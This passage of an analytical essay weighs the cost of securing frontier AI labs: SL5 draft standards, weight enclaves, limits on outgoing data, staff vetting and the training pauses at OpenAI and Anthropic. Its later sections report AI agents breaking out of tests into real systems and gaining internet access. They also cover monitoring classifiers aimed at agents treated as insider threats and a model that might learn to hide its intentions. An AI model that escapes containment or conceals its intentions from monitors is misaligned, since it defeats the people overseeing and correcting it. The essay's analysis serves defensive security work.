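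Early access helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers catch up. The PHP team took about ten weeks to prepare its patches, well within Epoch's six or seven months. At their recent pace, the maintainers who received Anthropic's reports would need nearly four years to clear their backlog. A company that controls its own software and can install patches quickly may therefore finish in time, while one that relies on volunteers and old equipment falls behind.

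Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders, who he thinks cannot yet use it as freely. An attacker can let an agent try many things and ignore the failures, but a defender who gives an agent control of a hospital's network has to worry about what it might break. High-assurance sites may have more difficulty than most defenders because they need approval before installing a new AI tool.

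### Defences that end a class of attack

Attackers' progress matters less if defenders can remove the weakness an attack depends on. The Windows XP update ended the worms this way, and new processors made the Meltdown defences unnecessary. Google has also reduced memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory, from 76 per cent of the vulnerabilities in its Android phone software in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. It avoided the cost of rewriting everything by mostly leaving the old code alone and writing new code in languages that prevent such mistakes.

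A defence that eliminates one kind of flaw, such as a safer programming language, can hold down costs for decades, because even better attackers cannot exploit a flaw that no longer exists. But it leaves other weaknesses open. In most of the 2026 incidents in which AI models reached real systems during tests, the models used basic means such as exposed passwords, which safer programming languages would not have prevented. It is also hard to predict which defences will last, since the cryptography that now needs replacing once looked like one of the most durable.

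### Cheap attacks and sites built to resist states

Cheaper attacks may matter little to a site already designed with a hostile state in mind. An SL5 site is meant to withstand an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion, so its owners have no reason to redesign it when a criminal can hire an AI hacker for $168. The NCSC's field evidence supports this view. The recent wave of AI-assisted attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agency is concerned that organisations that neglect the basics now have less room for error.

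However, states can use the same models, and $1 billion buys more when AI does some of the work of human experts. The most capable states run only a handful of top-priority operations at a time, partly because expert hackers are scarce. If AI removes that limit, states could put the same effort into each of many more targets. A site once too unimportant for such an operation would then need stronger protection, even if the best attack were no better than before.

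Zero Energy is also evidence that AI doesn't help only weak attackers, because the models did original research on a hardened network. The two results are consistent if most attackers don't yet need AI's most advanced abilities because so many victims still have simple weaknesses. As those victims improve, attackers will have more reason to use those abilities. High-assurance sites also depend on ordinary suppliers, so cheap attacks on a contractor or software maker could give a state an easier way in.

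### How to measure constant-protection cost

The fall from $429 to $168 shows that a fixed set of controls was giving less protection, at least under test conditions. It doesn't show how much a defender would have to spend to restore that protection. The amount could be very small if one inexpensive change stopped both models. Four kinds of measurement could show whether it is rising.

| Area | What to hold constant | Sign of rising cost |
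|---|---|---|
| Test network | Chance that the latest attack tools take it over | The yearly cost of all its defences rises |
| Patching | Share of flaws patched before attackers use them | Patching takes more labour per computer |
| Monitoring | Chance of catching an intruder in time | Staff and computing cost more per system |
| Cryptography | Strength against the best known attack | Migration costs more per year of use |

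AISI could adapt Zero Energy for this purpose. It would give a team of defenders the best available AI tools and let them strengthen the network until GPT-6.2 Astra failed as consistently as GPT-5.6 Sol had. It would then record the team's hours, the price of any new equipment and the inconvenience to simulated staff. It would repeat the exercise with each new generation of models.

Suppose a team's defences cost $2 million a year and the best attackers succeed in 10 per cent of runs. A year later, experience has cut the cost of those defences to $1.7 million, but new models succeed in 60 per cent of runs. If the team needs another $500,000 of defences to bring the rate back to 10 per cent, the total is $2.2 million and the cost of constant protection has risen by 10 per cent. If AI helps the team do it for $200,000, the total is $1.9 million and the cost has fallen by 5 per cent.

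A single year's result could be misleading, because a redesign that is expensive at first may defeat several later generations of attackers. Researchers would therefore need to spread one-time spending over the years the redesign remained useful. For sites that must resist attacks by states, they would also need testers who can bribe staff, tamper with deliveries and spend months preparing. These tests would cost much more than tests on a cyber range, and governments would probably keep many of the results secret.

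## Expert forecasts and early records from frontier AI companies

No AI company regularly publishes figures for the money it spends on security or the research time it loses to it, so outsiders cannot plot how either changes with experience. The available evidence is expert forecasts and a few accounts of what companies did on particular occasions. A single account can show what caused a delay, but not whether the next attempt was easier.

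### RAND's judgement in 2024

RAND's benchmarks for each security level list measures without prices, but RAND did estimate how long some of the work would take. A company that gave the urgent steps enough priority could complete most of them within about a year. These steps include gathering all copies of the model weights in a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. The measures needed against the most capable states might take around five years to develop and install. RAND therefore advised companies to begin early, and expected them to need help from national security agencies.

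Some of the necessary equipment did not exist. For example, RAND wanted a device that would hold a model's weights and answer queries without releasing them, much as banks use sealed modules to hold encryption keys. The researchers left out ideas that needed novel research or might prove impossible, so they saw the gap mainly as an engineering problem, the kind that experience usually helps with.

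RAND's experts disagreed about two of the measures most likely to slow research. Some insisted that a company could not protect its weights unless it cut the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also argued over limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters thought these limits would prevent theft with little effect on legitimate work, while opponents thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely harm research.

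RAND suggested that better software could ease the first dispute. A researcher who can run experiments on the weights through a restricted program does not need permission to copy them. The company would build the program once and then lose less research time every year.

Isolation also takes continuing work, even for organisations with decades of practice. Many Secret and Top Secret networks run automatic tests for internet connections that should not exist. One expert told RAND that unintended communication on such networks occurred about 300 times a year.

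### How the SL5 draft standard works

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published the first draft of a standard for reaching SL5, the top security level. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a supplement to the NIST catalogue from which government programmes choose their controls. The draft covers only requirements that take years to prepare, because the Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

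A company would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit inside that network in "weight enclaves", which are smaller isolated networks rather than protected areas on a chip. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, so researchers could not quickly try out new code on the model. Researchers elsewhere on the isolated network would submit approved jobs and receive the results across a boundary that limits outgoing data.

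Everything on the isolated network, including the researchers' terminals, would be inside shielded rooms with interlocking doors and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. New training data and other outside material would stay in a separate area while software searched it for hidden attacks and people reviewed what the software flagged.

The draft also sorts staff into five levels of vetting. Only people at the highest level could enter the shielded rooms without a continuous escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. If 300 researchers without that vetting used the rooms and one escort could watch five of them, the company would need 60 escorts. With practice, the company could vet people faster and so need fewer escorts, but each remaining escort would still have to stay for the whole visit.

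### Limiting the data that leaves

The limit on outgoing data is meant to stop theft even if nobody notices the thief. It works because weights are very large and most useful results are small. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and 10,000 AI agents in the enclave each write 50 tokens a second. At 4 bytes per token, they produce 2 megabytes of text a second. If the company sets the limit at that rate, a thief who controlled the whole channel could remove the weights in less than 12 days.

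Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send out less data, such as removing the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If that reasoning makes up 90 per cent of the text, the company can cut the limit to a tenth, and the theft would take about 116 days. Engineers could probably get better at this with practice, as they learn which outputs researchers need.

Progress in AI could undo some of the gain. If a later model has the same abilities but takes up only 500 gigabytes, the thief would need 29 days to steal it at the lower limit. To restore the old protection, the company would have to cut its outgoing data by another three-quarters. The limiting device would cost the same to run, but researchers would have to work with much less output.

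Each weight enclave must also stay within one building. If two enclaves need to exchange more data than the limit allows, someone has to carry encrypted drives between them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might rule out training one model across several sites and have asked for ways around the problem.

### What practice could cheapen

| Requirement | Work that practice could reduce | What would remain |
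|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Bringing in software and reference material | Screening everything that enters |
| Weight enclaves | Testing and signing code | No free experimentation on the weights |
| Limit on outgoing data | Choosing which results to send out | A ceiling that depends on the size of the weights |
| Staff vetting | Interviews and background checks | Escorts and the two-person rule |
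| Shielded buildings | Design, if companies share plans | Construction time |
| Secure AI chips | Checking chips on delivery | Years of design before manufacture |

Chips may be the hardest item to speed up. A company must persuade the manufacturer to include the security features before the design is final, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can gain that influence afterward. They consider Nvidia's Blackwell chips inadequate for SL5, partly because the protection depends on an enclave in the server's main processor and the commercial guarantees exclude physical attacks. The small slowdowns that benchmarks found on Blackwell therefore don't measure the overhead of the security the draft requires.

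Screening is a different kind of obstacle because the best available tools cannot reliably find attacks that a skilled opponent has hidden in training data. According to the draft, reliable detection will take research breakthroughs. A company could become very efficient at running the current tools and still miss the attacks.

The draft does not estimate what any of this would cost, and its only dollar figure is the attacker's budget. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need "tens of billions in funding". That total includes the billions a large AI data centre would cost without any special protection, so the overhead would be smaller. If a secure facility cost $30 billion and an ordinary one of the same capacity cost $24 billion, the overhead would be $6 billion, or 25 per cent. Nevo wants the government to build small pilots first, which would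 run finished models but not train new ones. These pilots could measure the overhead before anyone committed to the full sum.

The draft would avoid one delay in the government practice it copies, because the company's own security chief, rather than an outside official, would certify the shielded rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. If it does not, the shorter wait would mean weaker protection.

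### A large tax, or a problem for early design

Some AI safety researchers expect SL5 to slow a company's work substantially, particularly if the company adopts it in a hurry. Staff would have to wait for permission to run experiments or install tools, and could discuss their results with fewer colleagues. Replacing small outside software packages with internal versions would take time and might introduce new flaws, since far fewer people would have used and tested the replacements.

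The Task Force shares some of these worries. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) argued that government clearances are too slow for the AI industry. She also thought that dividing information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce productivity too much to be practical, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She wanted companies to adapt government methods where they could and otherwise invent their own.

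The draft follows that approach by replacing government clearances with private vetting and letting staff work from secure offices in cities such as San Francisco over encrypted links. Both choices should make SL5 much less disruptive. But the draft expresses uncertainty about whether private vetting is good enough and whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state. If either measure proves inadequate, the company will have to add stronger ones, which will bring back some of the disruption.

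Preparing early can make the move to stronger security less disruptive. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short essay for company security chiefs, proposes preparations that barely disturb researchers. A company could lay extra network cables and leave them unused. With employees' consent, it could record which websites they rely on and find substitutes, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. It could also let researchers try an early version of a secure tool for using the model weights, collect their complaints, and let them return to the old method while engineers improved the tool. If the company waited until an emergency, researchers would have to use whatever tool it could produce quickly.

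Google similarly simulated the restrictions of its new BeyondCorp network before moving computers onto it. The method is sensible, but it mostly reduces the disruption of switching to SL5. Escorts, screening and slower access to the model would continue every year afterwards.

### The AI 2027 forecast and later events

*Security Forecast* (Dean, April 2025) gives the most detailed public timetable. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. In the scenario, China steals a leading American model's weights in early 2027, and the US government then helps the model's developer go from security level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months.

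| Source | Starting point | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | The technology of 2024 | Perhaps five years |
| Dean, 2025 | Level 3, with top-priority government help | About 12 months |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | Slow items already in place | Six months |

Each estimate starts from a more advanced position, so the falling numbers do not mean that SL5 is getting easier. The six-month estimate counts only from when a company decides to activate SL5, after years of construction and chip design. Security professionals whom Dean polled at workshops tended to think SL5 would take more than six months even with top-priority government help.

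Dean's forecast of the level of protection has held up fairly well so far. He expected companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stay at level 2 until 2026 and then reach level 3, which roughly matches the outside assessments of December 2026, though Anthropic disputes them. The comparison is loose because Dean defines each level as a 95 per cent chance of defeating the corresponding attackers, and nobody has published a test of that.

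He was less accurate about timing within the period. He thought companies would have little reason to restrict the data leaving their data centres until 2026, but Anthropic began doing so in May 2025. He expected the most expensive step, the rush from level 3 to level 5, to happen in 2027, so his view of how hard it will be is still untested.

### Anthropic's first high-security measures

Anthropic introduced those limits as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for its more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and computers can run only approved programs.

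Anthropic took many of these controls from other security-conscious organisations, and such outside experience can reduce overhead faster than a company's own practice. The limits on outgoing data were more unusual, and Anthropic called its first version preliminary. It has continued to release leading models with the limits in place, so a mild version is evidently compatible with commercial work. This only partly supports RAND's more optimistic experts, because the SL5 draft calls for a stricter, hardware-enforced limit.

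In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic expected the first version to be imperfect and hoped to "rapidly learn, iterate, and debug it". Outsiders could check whether that happened if the company reported how often the limits blocked legitimate transfers and how long staff waited for a second person's approval. If both figures fell while the limits stayed equally strict, experience would have reduced the overhead.

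A later episode shows that an incident can add to the work. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests after its models reached real systems, then resumed them with stronger isolation, live monitoring and stricter rules for the firms that run the tests. Each test probably takes more preparation now, though later ones may become easier as the firms get used to the rules.

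### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's record is more informative about delay. After its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the company paused some of its training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring software introduced afterwards must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the training run or test if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

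The delay lasted longer than two weeks for many teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of jobs stayed paused until engineers moved them to upgraded systems. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research first. Most of this migration is one-time work, and engineers probably got faster at it with practice.

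The second pause began less than five weeks after OpenAI announced the first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

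The second pause lasted 11 days, three fewer than the first, but the difference is not evidence of learning because the two pauses had different causes and affected different work. The need for a second pause suggests that the first round of changes was not enough. The 35 seconds is not directly comparable with the earlier hour, because most of the hour is for detecting a problem and deciding whether it is real. Practice should reduce the number of false alarms that staff cannot resolve in time. If ten such alarms a month each stop a run for two hours, the run loses about 3 per cent of its time. Cutting them to two a month would reduce the loss to 0.6 per cent.

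Removing live internet access will also add continuing overhead. Models learning to search the web or use online tools must now train on saved copies, which somebody has to collect and refresh. OpenAI made the change within weeks, far faster than RAND's five years, but training without the internet falls well short of SL5 because it does not require shielded buildings, new chips or a separate staff network.

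OpenAI also now requires a review before each new model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public. The first reviews will probably be slow, and later ones may be able to reuse much of the evidence. But if each new model is more dangerous, reviewers may have to ask for more evidence.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gives a rare figure for overhead at a frontier company. It reports that the safety measures, apparently mainly the monitoring, increase computing during development by 20 per cent. On development work that needs $1 billion of computing, that would be $200 million. The figure is second-hand and may be rough. It also measures protection against the company's own models more than protection against spies, although the two overlap. If OpenAI published the same figure every year, along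 with the share of planted violations that the monitoring caught, it would create the first real series on whether this overhead is falling.

The overhead could plausibly fall as classifiers improve. According to Help Net Security, a simple classifier checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. The investigators presumably use far more computing per case than the classifier, so a more accurate classifier would save money by sending them fewer false alarms. A model that learned to hide its intentions would raise the cost.

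### AI researchers on an isolated network

Much of the expected burden of SL5 falls on people, who dislike working in windowless rooms without their phones and need vetting before they can enter. AI agents don't have to travel to a secure site or pass a background check. The draft's main use case is a company whose AI agents do nearly all of its research, running experiments in confined parts of the isolated network, outside the weight enclaves.

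Automation would also let the company share secrets with fewer people. Dean expected the number of employees with access to the latest research ideas to fall from about 2,000 to 200, and then to around 100. Based on the Manhattan Project, he assumed that roughly 0.5 per cent of such staff secretly work for a foreign state. At that rate, and assuming each case is independent, the chance of at least one spy is 63 per cent among 200 people and 39 per cent among 100.

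Smaller teams matter more for protecting ideas than for protecting weights, because limiting outgoing data does little to protect ideas. An important insight may fit in a kilobyte, which an employee can memorise. RAND's later framework for protecting such insights lists 44 routes of attack, compared with 38 for weights. Protecting both costs more, but a company could offset some of the increase by reducing the number of people it must vet and monitor.

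Agents could greatly reduce the human time lost to isolation. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, and isolation wastes a fifth of their time, for a loss of $200 million a year. If agents take over most of the work and only 100 people need to enter the isolated network, the loss falls to $20 million.

But those agents use a lot of computing, and they are also potential insider threats. If they need $5 billion of computing a year and monitoring adds 20 per cent, the monitoring costs $1 billion, five times what the company used to lose in researchers' time. Most of that should not count as a cost of isolation, because the company would need to monitor such capable agents on an ordinary network too. Isolation may even be partly free, because the barriers that keep spies out also contain the agents. OpenAI removed internet access to contain agents.

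Agents would still lose some productivity. They could not look up a new paper or download a software package until it had passed screening, and expensive chips might sit idle while they waited. They would also need human supervision. The researchers who used AI agents to verify xv6 often had to redirect the agents. If supervisors had to enter a shielded room each time, agents would spend longer on mistakes and waste more computing.

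It should soon be possible to measure this loss. MATS, a research training programme, reports that the Task Force is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies. The Task Force could give the same agents the same research project with and without the SL5 restrictions, and compare the computing and human hours each run needed. Repeating the test each year with a fixed set of agents would show whether engineers were getting better at running an isolated network. Testers would also need to try to steal a dummy set of weights each time, to check whether the work had become faster only because the barriers were weaker.
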